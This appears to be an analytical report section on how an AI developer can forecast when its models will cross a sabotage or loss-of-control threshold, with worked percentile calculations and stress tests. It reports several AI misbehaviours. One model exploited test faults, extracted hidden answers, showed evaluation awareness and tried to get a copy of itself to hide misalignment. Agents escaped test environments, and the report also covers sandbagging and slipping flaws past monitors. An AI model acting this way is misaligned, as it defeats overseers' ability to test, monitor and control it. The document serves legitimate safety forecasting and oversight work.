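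By November the group had revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They were influenced most by METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

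A model that could replace a company's researchers would very probably be past METR's AI R&D tier, but it might or might not be able to deceive a monitor. Both of the group's recent updates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That assumption is appropriate for scheduling safeguards, but the 2027 date will probably be too early if companies or governments intervene.

Questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and see the combined prediction, can also be a poor match for the capabilities needed for loss of control. Its long-running question on the first "general AI" system requires, among other things, that the system be able to assemble a model car from instructions. The forecast date therefore depends partly on robotics, which has little to do with sabotaging a monitoring program. But forecasters on Metaculus can update their predictions at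 any time, whereas a survey can be out of date by the time it is published.

Forecasts of harm are even less suitable as a substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert gives only a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 5% chance that one does by 2050.

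### Should a developer use outsiders' forecasts?

The main argument for using outside forecasters is that they have less at stake than developers. A developer that expects to cross a threshold soon has to pay for safeguards and perhaps delay a product, which gives it a motive to forecast a late date. It may also have a motive to forecast an early one, since investors like to hear that a company's models are about to become much more capable. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. This doesn't show who is right, but a developer whose forecast differs greatly from every outside group's should have to explain the difference.

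Outsiders know less about the newest models, and even a lag of weeks can matter. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April, it gave panelists a baseline of 1.5 hours for the longest 80% horizon. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, and METR's published figure for that model was twice the baseline. Starting one doubling behind is a serious handicap when forecasting a threshold that may be 18 months away.

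Outside forecasts are also less independent of the developer's own than they appear. The institute's panel answers questions about METR's time horizons, and the AI Futures Project relied on METR's measurements in its April and November updates. If the developer extrapolates METR's trend and treats these two groups' agreement as independent confirmation, it counts much of the same evidence more than once.

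The poor fit of the questions is the easiest problem to fix, because the developer can ask its own. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in a pilot survey, which asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions (METR, 2025). A frontier developer could afford a panel of that size. It could show the members confidential test results from an unreleased model and ask when a model will pass the sabotage test, under the exact resolution criteria. The members would lose some independence because the developer would choose and pay them. An outside organisation could run the panel to reduce this problem.

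The developer could also divide the forecast according to what each side knows, with its staff predicting when new models will finish training and the outside panel estimating the chance that each one crosses the threshold. Suppose the staff expect new models in months 5 and 13, and the panel gives the first a 10% chance of crossing and the second a 30% chance if the first has not crossed. The chance of a crossing by month 15 is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. If the second training run slips to month 17, that chance falls to 10%, although nobody has changed their view of the models. An outside forecaster who had not heard about the delay would still give 37%.

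## The written justification: from evidence to percentiles

The illustrative developer has a trend in time horizons, three models' results on its sabotage test and the answers of an expert panel. It has to turn this evidence into percentiles and explain in writing how it did so. METR's template framework has an entry for this, headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". METR leaves every field blank. It prints the entry only for cyber offence and tells developers to repeat it for each of the other risks.

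### The template, field by field

The opening sentence asks for a probability and a number of months. The lead time of the slowest safeguard is a more useful number to enter than the median, because "50%" and "18 months" would only repeat the 50th percentile given further down. For the illustrative developer, that lead time is 12 months, and the developer rounds the 32% chance of a crossing in that time to 30%.

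In the same sentence, the developer states which event it is forecasting. In August 2025 METR wrote about capabilities "exceeding our current highest risk tier", which a reader could take to mean the highest tier in the framework. In November METR changed this to the highest tier "reached by any of our existing models", which is clearer and closer to the EU Code.

For loss of control, the wording needs another change, because "highest" only makes sense if the tiers are ordered, and METR's AI R&D and sabotage tiers are not. A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours has probably passed the AI R&D tier, since one way to reach that tier is to complete eight-hour machine-learning projects half the time. The same model might be far from the sabotage tier. A developer should therefore write a separate entry for each tier and name the tier in it.

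Three text fields follow the three percentiles: justification, underlying assumptions and uncertainty factors. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires all three kinds of information but sets no level of detail, and METR doesn't explain how the fields differ. One workable division is to put the argument from evidence to numbers in the justification, whatever the developer holds fixed in the assumptions, and whatever its range already covers in the uncertainty factors. Suppose a new data centre opens a year late. If the developer assumed that computing power would grow on schedule, its forecast no longer applies. If it listed computing power as an uncertainty factor, its range should already allow for the delay. Listing computing power in both fields would let the developer choose between these readings afterwards.

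### Deriving 6, 18 and 54 months

The developer had measured its best model's time horizon at 12 hours with its ordinary tools. For the written forecast, it repeats the measurements with the best tools it can build, and the horizons of its last three models rise by a third, to 4, 8 and 16 hours. Their success rates on the sabotage test stay the same, because the evaluator had already used the most capable version of each model. The line through those results still reaches the threshold after about 4.5 more doublings, but at a horizon of about 365 hours instead of 275. The forecast doesn't change if every horizon is off by the same factor, but it does if only the newest model's horizon is wrong, and 16 hours is already at the limit of what METR considers reliable.

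The time to the threshold, T, is the number of doublings still needed, N, multiplied by the doubling time, D. The developer has to give a range for both N and D.

The median of 4.5 for N comes from only three models. If the oldest model had succeeded ten more times in its 500 attempts, the line would have reached the threshold after 8.3 doublings. With ten fewer successes, it would have done so after 2.5. The expert panel gave a 10% chance that two doublings would be enough and a 50% chance that a little over four would be. The developer settles on an 80% range of 1.7 to 11.8 doublings, which is wider than the test results suggest, because nobody knows whether the ability to sabotage rises steadily with the time horizon.

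For D, METR's published doubling times run from about 2.9 to 6.4 months, depending on which models it includes. The developer uses a median of 4 months and an 80% range of 2.4 to 6.8 months, which leaves some room for progress to speed up or slow down.

If N and D are lognormal, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of two bell curves:

ln T = ln N + ln D

The sum of two independent bell curves is another bell curve, so T is lognormal too. Its median is 4.5 × 4 = 18 months. Its variance, the square of the spread sigma, is the sum of the two variances. The developer's range for N corresponds to a sigma of 0.75 and its range for D to a sigma of 0.415, which gives

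0.75² + 0.415² = 0.5625 + 0.1722 ≈ 0.857².

With a sigma of 0.857, the 10th percentile is a third of the median (18 / 3 = 6 months) and the 90th percentile is three times the median (18 × 3 = 54 months).

Multiplying the two inputs' 10th percentiles, and then their 90th percentiles, gives a range of 4 to 80 months. This range is too wide if the inputs are independent, because they are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction.

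The number of doublings accounts for about 77% of the variance and the doubling time for the other 23%. If the developer knew exactly how many doublings it needed, its range would shrink to 11–31 months, whereas if it knew only the exact doubling time, the range would still be 7–47 months. The developer would therefore learn more by running its sabotage test on a dozen old models than by refining its estimate of the doubling time, even though public debate about AI timelines is largely about the trend.

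Converting the doublings back into hours is a useful check. The low end, 1.7 doublings, is a horizon of about 52 hours. The high end, 11.8 doublings, is about 57,000 hours, or more than 28 years of full-time work. A model that could complete projects of that length half the time could very likely slip a flaw past today's monitor. The high end therefore makes sense only as an allowance for the possibility that skill at long projects has little to do with skill at hiding things, and the developer should say so. A sceptical reader may conclude that the late tail is too long, and can do so only because the developer showed its inputs.

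### When the inputs move together

The calculation so far assumes that D and N are independent, but they may be correlated. If researchers find a training method that improves models at everything, including concealment, time horizons would double faster and models would need fewer doublings to pass the sabotage test. Both changes would bring the crossing forward. If researchers find no such method, D and N are both likely to be high, and the crossing would come later.

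When the inputs rise and fall together, extreme values reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. The variance gains a third term:

σ_T² = σ_N² + σ_D² + 2ρσ_Nσ_D

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two inputs. The median is 18 months for any ρ between −1 and 1.

| Correlation | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Chance of a crossing within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.8 months | 41 months | 5% |
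| 0 | 6 months | 54 months | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 months | 67 months | 14% |
| 1 | 4.0 months | 80 months | 17% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The correlation could also be negative. If companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can score, time horizons may double quickly while the ability to deceive a monitor lags behind. A short doubling time would then go with a large number of doublings, which would narrow the range. There are plausible arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation, so zero is a reasonable central choice. But an early crossing does more damage to the developer's plans than a late one, so the developer should also publish the range for a correlation of 0.5.

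Few people can estimate a correlation directly, so the developer can instead ask its panel how likely the doubling time is to be above 4 months if the number of doublings turns out to be above 4.5. If the inputs are independent, the answer is 50%. With lognormal inputs, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so an answer of two thirds corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, the mathematician Roger Cooke calls the nuclear studies of the 1990s the most influential in developing methods for eliciting dependence.

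The developer has already built in one strong correlation, perhaps without noticing, by using a single unknown doubling time for the whole period. If the first doubling is fast, all the later ones are too. If the doubling times were independent, fast and slow ones would partly offset each other, and this part of the spread would shrink by about half. The single doubling time is probably the better choice, because factors that speed up progress, such as more computing power, tend to last more than a few months.

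### What each assumption needs behind it

The forecast depends on how much computing power the developer will have for training. The evidence for this is unusually solid, since it consists of signed contracts for chips and data centres, the dates of planned training runs, and the share of computing power the company will reserve for training rather than serving customers. But it doesn't reach far enough ahead. The development plans that the Code requires cover only six months, and the illustrative developer sees just a 10% chance of the crossing in that time. Even contracts that run for 24 months would leave a 37% chance that the crossing comes after they end, or never.

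Better algorithms are harder to document because the relevant ones don't exist yet. The developer can measure past gains by training a small model with this year's methods until it matches the score of a small model from last year. If it needs a third of the computing power that last year's model used, better algorithms have tripled effective compute in a year. Several years of such measurements would show whether the rate is steady, since a single year's gain could reflect one lucky discovery.

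AI systems may also speed up the research that produces their successors. METR lists some evidence a company could collect on this: staff surveys on productivity, the share of code and papers that AI writes, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people work with AI than without it. Uplift studies are the best of these. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Newer tools are far better, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on surveys. The share of code that AI writes is also a weak measure, since faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for experiments.

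The developer must not count this speed-up twice. A doubling time measured over the past year already reflects whatever help AI gave researchers that year, so the developer should adjust it only for help beyond that level.

Capability elicitation affects both the starting point and the slope of the trend. If the developer tested its old models with crude tools and its new one with good tools, part of the apparent trend is an improvement in tools. METR suggests that a company give its evaluators several facts that would also be useful in a justification. One is whether the company spent at least one full-time week eliciting the model's abilities on complex tasks. Another is whether someone with general experience of language models but no special knowledge of this one could match the company's best results using a simple set-up. A third is whether any training silently reduced a dangerous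 ability. A week is a low bar for a forecast that may determine when the company starts building a safeguard, so the developer should state how much time it spent.

Finally, the developer has to allow for the delay between training and release. It can start its forecast from its newest internal model. A constant delay doesn't affect the doubling time in public trends, but a growing delay makes it look too long. Suppose companies release models one month after training, and a year later the delay has grown to four months. Two models released 12 months apart would then have finished training only 9 months apart. If the time horizon doubled three times between them, the doubling time is 3 months by training date, but outsiders using release dates would calculate 4 months. The developer can check its own training dates, but for other companies' models it may have to rely on reports of internal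 use.

### The completed entry

The illustrative developer can now fill in METR's fields for its sabotage threshold, and it adds one field of its own at the end.

> *Illustrative entry for an invented developer (loss of control, sabotage tier)*
>
> *Timeline estimate.* We estimate a 30% probability that one of our models will pass our sabotage test within 12 months.
>
> - 10th percentile: 6 months
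> - 50th percentile: 18 months
> - 90th percentile: 54 months
>
> *Justification.* Our best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. It succeeded in 50 of 500 attempts at the test, and passing requires 250. A line fitted to our last three models reaches that threshold after 4.5 more doublings of the time horizon (80% range 1.7 to 11.8). We expect a doubling time of 4 months (80% range 2.4 to 6.8). We multiplied the number of doublings by the doubling time, treating both as lognormal and independent. The annex contains the test results, the calculation and each panelist's answers.
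>
> *Underlying assumptions.* We will not pause the training of our most capable models for more than three months. Our training compute will grow fourfold a year; our contracts cover the first 24 months. Algorithms will keep improving at about the average rate of the past three years. We spent three weeks per model on elicitation and used the same tools for all three. We count internal models from the day training ends.
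>
> *Uncertainty factors.* The number of doublings accounts for 77% of the variance, mainly because we have tested few models and do not know how closely time horizons track the ability to sabotage. The doubling time accounts for the rest, and its range allows for AI speeding up our research further. A correlation of 0.5 between the two would widen the timeline's 80% range to 5–67 months.
>
> *What would change this estimate.* We expect a model with a 32-hour time horizon to succeed in about 75 of 500 attempts. We will issue a new forecast if the result is below 40 or above 125, if a training run slips by more than three months, or if we give our agents new permissions.

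The figures in the last field come from the same fitted line. If the 32-hour model succeeded 125 times, a new line through all four results would put the threshold about 1.9 doublings away, compared with the 3.5 the developer expects to remain then. If the model succeeded only 40 times, the threshold would be about 8 doublings away on the new line.

### What makes a justification adequate

Suppose the developer had written only, "Based on internal evaluations and expert judgment, we expect to reach this tier in one to four years, although progress is uncertain." A regulator probably could not reject that as a breach of the Code, which sets no minimum standard for the reasoning. But nobody could check it, and the company's staff would not know when to revise it.

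A justification is adequate if another competent team could start from the same evidence and arrive at roughly the same percentiles. The second team should receive the raw test results and the panel's answers, and should choose its own ranges before it sees the developer's. Choosing the ranges is where judgment enters, so repeating the final multiplication isn't enough. If the second team put the number of doublings between 2.5 and 8 and accepted the developer's other inputs, it would get a range of about 8 to 39 months. The two teams would still disagree, but they would know that they disagree only about the number of doublings and could discuss what evidence would settle it.

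Each input also needs a source that the second team can look up: a test result, a contract, a published trend or the judgment of a named person. Judgment is a legitimate source, but the developer should not present it as measurement. The upper end of 11.8 doublings, for example, is largely a guess, and the developer should say so. The developer can also adjust figures by hand, but should record each figure before and after the change, and the reason for it.

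Lastly, the justification should specify in advance what evidence would change the forecast. The Code requires something similar in the report on each model, where a developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer has grounds to update the report. The Code has no such rule for the timeline estimates in the framework, which seems like an oversight, since a forecast goes out of date faster than most of the reasoning around it. The Code does require a changelog explaining how and why a developer has updated its framework. If the developer had also listed conditions for changing its forecast, readers could compare them with the explanation in the changelog.

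A company will keep its chip contracts and the test results of an unreleased model confidential, so outsiders can't reproduce its forecast in full. The AI Office can, because it sees the framework without redactions, and so can an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The public version can still include the formula and the ranges for N and D, which would help a competitor little.

### Standards from nuclear risk assessment

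Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. To decide how strong a power plant must be, they need to know how often an earthquake will shake the site harder than a given level, but severe earthquakes are rare and experts disagree about the models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published guidance by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) on how to use expert judgment for these estimates, and reports that many studies followed it over the next 15 years. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the practical instructions for the process, whereas METR's three text fields come with no instructions.

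Two features of the nuclear process would improve a threshold forecast. Peer reviewers follow a study as it proceeds, so they can object to a choice before the results depend on it. The team also tries to represent and weight the full range of technically defensible interpretations instead of pressing the experts to agree. When engineers updated the models of ground shaking for central and eastern North America, they based the weights partly on how well each model matched recorded earthquakes. The illustrative developer could likewise weight methods of forecasting time horizons by how well each would have predicted the time horizons of the developer's past models.

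Cooke's method for combining expert judgments, which analysts have also used in nuclear studies, is stricter about evidence. Reviewers must be able to see who the experts were and what each answered, and to repeat the calculation. The method also tests the experts with questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts in Uncertainty's *Introducing structured expert judgement* sets similar requirements, including written reasons for each assessment, reproducible calculations, checks against data where possible, and no hidden incentives for the experts. An AI company's own staff would struggle to meet the last requirement.

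Control questions would take an AI developer little effort. It could ask its panel to predict the scores of ten older models on the sabotage test, with an 80% range for each, before showing the results. If only four of the ten true scores fell within an expert's ranges, the developer would have good reason to give that expert's forecast less weight. This would identify experts who misjudge their own uncertainty, though it wouldn't prove that the others can forecast 18 months ahead.

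The comparison is limited because AI developers have a few years of data and keep changing their methods, while geologists have records of past earthquakes and can expect a fault to behave next year much as it did last year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, and finds that developers and researchers have so far made comparatively little use of established risk management. Without a consensus, the range of defensible interpretations is wide, and a better procedure may not narrow it.

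A full seismic study can also take years, and the illustrative developer's median date might pass before it is finished. A developer with 18 months could reasonably skip the long series of workshops. It could still appoint two or three outside reviewers on the first day, write down the reason for every input and spend an afternoon on control questions.

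## Stress-testing the forecast before it is used

The illustrative developer has a median of 18 months and a written argument for it. Before anyone schedules a safeguard around that date, the developer should look for weaknesses in the forecast. The basic method is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input or assumption at a time, recalculating, and noting how far the dates move. Changes within the ranges the developer has already stated only show where the uncertainty comes from. If a plausible change falls outside those ranges, the forecast is too narrow and the developer should widen it.

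### The two inputs

The median is based on 4.5 doublings of the time horizon at four months each. METR's fastest and slowest published doubling times, 89 and 196 days, would move the median to 13 or 29 months. Both doubling times are within the developer's 80% range, so neither is a reason to change the forecast.

The number of doublings matters more, since the developer's uncertainty about it alone could put the date anywhere from 7 to 47 months away. More than one input can also be wrong at once. If crossing the threshold took only 1.7 doublings, the low end of the developer's range, and each doubling took 89 days, the crossing would come in month 5, earlier than either change would produce alone.

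### The pass mark

A model crosses the developer's threshold when it succeeds in half of its sabotage attempts. A reader might think a saboteur needs to be more reliable and set the threshold at 80%. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of the difference between the two success rates. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, a gap of about 2.4 doublings. Adding these to the original 4.5 doublings moves the median forecast to about 27 months.

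The size of the gap is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists METR figures that imply a gap of 2.4 doublings for GPT-5.2 and 3.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The line through the developer's own test results gives 2.8 doublings and a median of 29 months. Requiring 90% success would give a median of 36 months. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

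The developer should also try a lower pass mark. If the developer runs thousands of coding agents a day, a model has thousands of chances to insert a flaw, and a failed attempt may look like an ordinary bug. If a 20% success rate were enough, the developer's line would reach it after 1.7 doublings, or about 7 months. Changing the pass mark from 20% to 80% moves the median by 20 months, more than changing from METR's fastest doubling time to its slowest. Because the developer chose the pass mark, it should publish the dates for at least two alternatives.

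### The shape of the curve

So far every doubling takes as long as the last. METR fits its trend this way because an exponential matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. But suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

and the developer's median falls from 18 months to about 15. If each doubling takes 10% more time, the median rises to about 22.

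The best-known argument over this choice concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The scenario came with a model for forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons and gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

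In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal pointed out that this curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so all the doublings together take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date, so an AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks would get there as soon as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The critique also plots six curves that arguably fit the past data. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive in less than a year, in about ten years, or never.

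AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the point about the six curves. The group also concedes that it argued poorly for its own curve and that its code had a bug. But it now thinks it should have given more weight to faster-than-exponential growth. One reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Another is that long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns them should improve at all long tasks at once. The *Response* answers the nanosecond objection by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume that the first doubling takes longer, because doublings are harder for weaker AIs.

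That last reply is reasonable, but the answer then depends heavily on the first doubling time and the 10%, and the data don't settle either. The argument from shared skills is also contestable. titotal thinks that long tasks may be harder for language models than short ones, because there are far fewer worked examples of them to learn from. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, though the group's 2026 updates then moved its dates earlier.

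The new model was still sensitive to how quickly doublings get easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note presents an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, which leaves out time horizons and any faster-than-exponential growth in capability. The simpler model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. Only two parameters mattered much in its sensitivity analysis: how quickly better software becomes harder to find, and how quickly gains in capability turn into automated work. Both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036.

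This dispute matters much less for the illustrative developer, whose forecast spans only 4.5 doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last, the 90th percentile moves from 54 months to about 34 or 92, but the 10th percentile stays between 5.7 and 6.3 months. A crossing that early takes so few doublings that these changes have little effect. The developer should therefore spend little effort on the shape of the curve if it is scheduling a one-year safeguard, and much more if it is planning a five-year research programme.

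Eli Lifland, who wrote the part of the *Response* about the curve, expects horizons to grow clearly faster than exponentially once they reach weeks to months. The developer's threshold corresponds to about 365 hours, or nine working weeks, so the acceleration might begin just before a model crosses it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the acceleration has already begun for software tasks that are easy to check, where an AI can keep testing and correcting its own work. Sabotage seems different, because a model usually can't test the flaw it plants against the monitor first.

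### Errors in the measurements

In a January note from METR (2026) on the time-horizon method, one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of its results. Two months later, METR (2026) published a study of how much its results depend on modelling choices. A fix to the fitting procedure had just lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Shift in a projected date |
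|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months later |
| Leaving out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months later |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower (0% to 60%) | 2 months later (0 to 5) |

*Effects as METR estimated them. The shifts assume a fixed threshold in hours and four months per doubling.*

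Most of the corrections lower the horizons of the newest models. One reason is that these models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new scores were better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. This would cut the gap between the two horizons from 3.4 doublings to about 2, so the pass-mark test above also depends on how the fit treats failures on easy tasks. Another reason is that the estimates of task length are noisy. A task that looks extremely long probably has an overestimated length, and only the best models' horizons depend on such tasks.

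Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a handful of the public tasks, and its time horizon was 7 hours without the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of task, and that a few tasks can change a time horizon a lot.

For the illustrative developer, correcting such an error could make the forecast earlier. Suppose its newest model's true horizon is 35% below the measured 16 hours, and the older models' horizons are correct. The success rate on the sabotage test has then risen faster per doubling than the developer thought, and the line reaches the threshold after 3.6 more doublings instead of 4.5. At four months per doubling, the median is 14 months, four months earlier than before. But if METR overestimated the newest public models' horizons in the same way, the estimated doubling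 time is also too short. The three doublings measured over a year would be only 2.4, or one every five months, and the median would return to 18 months. The two errors then roughly cancel, so the developer should apply any correction to both its own models and the public trend.

Cheating causes a larger problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Scoring such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

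An increase from 11.3 hours to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, slightly more than the illustrative developer expects between its newest model and the threshold. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule shifts the forecast by more than a year and a half.

METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring useful work, since a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. It is less suitable for loss of control, because the ability to get around rules is part of the danger. Suppose the evaluators rejected 25 of the newest model's 500 sabotage attempts because it had disabled the monitor in a way the test didn't allow. If those attempts count, the model has succeeded 75 times instead of 50, and the median falls to 10 months. The developer should report both figures and explain what the model did in the disputed attempts.

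### Ability that the tests miss

A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do. The developer spent three weeks per model on elicitation, but someone else might get higher scores. The developer can check this by giving the newest model to an outside team with a larger budget, more time and permission to fine-tune.

Suppose the outside team raises the newest model's successes from 50 to 100. If better tools would help the older models by the same amount in log-odds, the line keeps its slope but starts higher, and the median falls to about 11 months. If the developer retests only its newest model, the line also becomes steeper, and the median falls to 7 months. The 7-month figure mixes the effect of better tools with that of better models, so the developer should retest the older models before using it.

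A model might also recognize a test and deliberately underperform. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol show substantial awareness that it was being tested and reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI shared incidents with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was still somewhat reassured, because the misbehavior was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught it. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

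This makes a sudden improvement in behavior hard to interpret. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't resolve this, because doing so would require deep access to a company's internal systems. The illustrative developer has such access and could compare the model's test results with its work in ordinary use. If the model routinely completes ten-hour projects for staff but fails ten-hour tasks in the test, the developer should suspect the test. The developer could also train the model on similar tasks and check whether its score rises much more than a little practice would explain.

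### Whether the threshold is already behind

So far we have assumed that no model yet has capabilities sufficient for loss of control. In 2026, AI agents being tested at more than one company escaped their test environments and reached other organisations' computer systems. A forecaster whose median is 18 months away has to explain why these incidents don't show that models already have those capabilities.

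The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, judged that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require, though they are improving in relevant areas. Similarly, METR thought in June that limited capability, more than good alignment, kept down the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models. Breaking out of a test environment takes serious capability, but a model would need other abilities to stay hidden from people looking for it, or to keep running after they try to stop it. In the known incidents, people found out what had happened and intervened.

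But this evidence has two weaknesses. The safety report came out in February, before the incidents, so it could not take them into account. And the known incidents are only the ones somebody noticed, so we can infer little from them about how often a model succeeds undetected.

The illustrative developer's newest model passed 50 of 500 attempts, far below the test's threshold of 250. The model could still have the underlying ability, so the developer should estimate the probability that it does. If the developer puts that probability at 5%, its 10th percentile for when a model will have the ability moves from 6 months away to 4.5, and its median moves from 18 months to 17. At 10%, the median is still 16 months away, but the 10th percentile is today.

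### Which tests move the early dates

A safeguard that arrives late does harm if the crossing comes early, so the 10th percentile deserves more attention than the median.

| Change | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 |
| Doubling time of 89 days | 13 | 4.4 |
| Doubling time of 196 days | 29 | 9.7 |
| 80% success required | 27 | 9.2 |
| 20% success is enough | 7 | 2.3 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 15 | 5.7 |
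| Each doubling 10% longer | 22 | 6.3 |
| Disputed attempts count as successes | 10 | 3.4 |
| Better elicitation, all models | 11 | 3.8 |
| 10% chance of having crossed already | 16 | 0 |

*Illustrative figures, in months. Apart from the stated change, each row keeps the original proportional spread in the inputs.*

The possibility that a model has already crossed the threshold moves the forecast's 10th percentile most. A lower pass mark has the next largest effect, followed by the treatment of disputed attempts and then elicitation. All four concern what today's models can do, so a developer that can fund only one more study should probably use it to test its current model more thoroughly.

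The ranking of these changes depends somewhat on the lead time. In the original forecast, a safeguard that takes a year has a 32% chance of being late. This rises to 39% with a 10% chance that the threshold has already been crossed, and to 52% with better elicitation. With both better elicitation and an 89-day doubling time, the median is 8 months and the 10th percentile is less than 3 months.

Capabilities can arrive earlier than forecast. Using data up to April 2026, one research group forecast that models' time horizon for reasoning without written steps would exceed 7 minutes by 2028. This ability matters for loss of control because overseers often rely on reading a model's written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the group's rough estimate that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate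 is uncertain because the model scores near the top of what the test can measure, but even the low end of the group's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

### Reviewers, a pre-mortem and incentives

Outside critics can find problems that forecasters would not think to look for when recalculating. The AI Futures Project offered to pay people who found faults in its *AI 2027* model, and it paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. The group reports that fixing the problems they raised, plus a few smaller ones it found itself, moved one version's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

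titotal found some of the problems only by reading the code. In the group's other method, for example, the write-up described a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. A graph that the group had promoted as its prediction did not come from the model either. The illustrative developer should therefore let its reviewers see the spreadsheet behind the finished entry.

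Reviewers also need to be free to disagree publicly. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood OpenAI's review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public facts, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance that reviewers may publish their own three percentiles, whatever else stays confidential.

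Another exercise is a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. The developer tells its staff to imagine that it is month 5 and a model has passed the sabotage test. Each person writes down the most likely cause before hearing anyone else's. One might suggest a new training method, another a better set of tools, and a third a batch of training data that taught concealment by accident. If the group gives each of three independent causes a 5% chance within six months, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The forecast allows only 10% for all causes combined, so either the causes are less likely than people think or the 10th percentile is too late. The developer should repeat the exercise with staff imagining that it is month 60 and no model has passed, to test the late end of the forecast.

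titotal argues against basing important decisions on forecasting models with so little validation and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answers that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The two positions are closer than they seem, because a stress test helps a developer find plans that still work if the forecast date is wrong. A developer that has signed the EU Code must produce an estimate in any case.

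The last check is who benefits from the date. The company may want a late date to put off spending or an early one to impress investors, and its safety team may win a larger budget if the date is early. These incentives can bias the forecast even when everyone is honest, because people tend to examine unwelcome results more closely. If they stop looking for errors once the date suits them, the forecast will drift toward the date they want.

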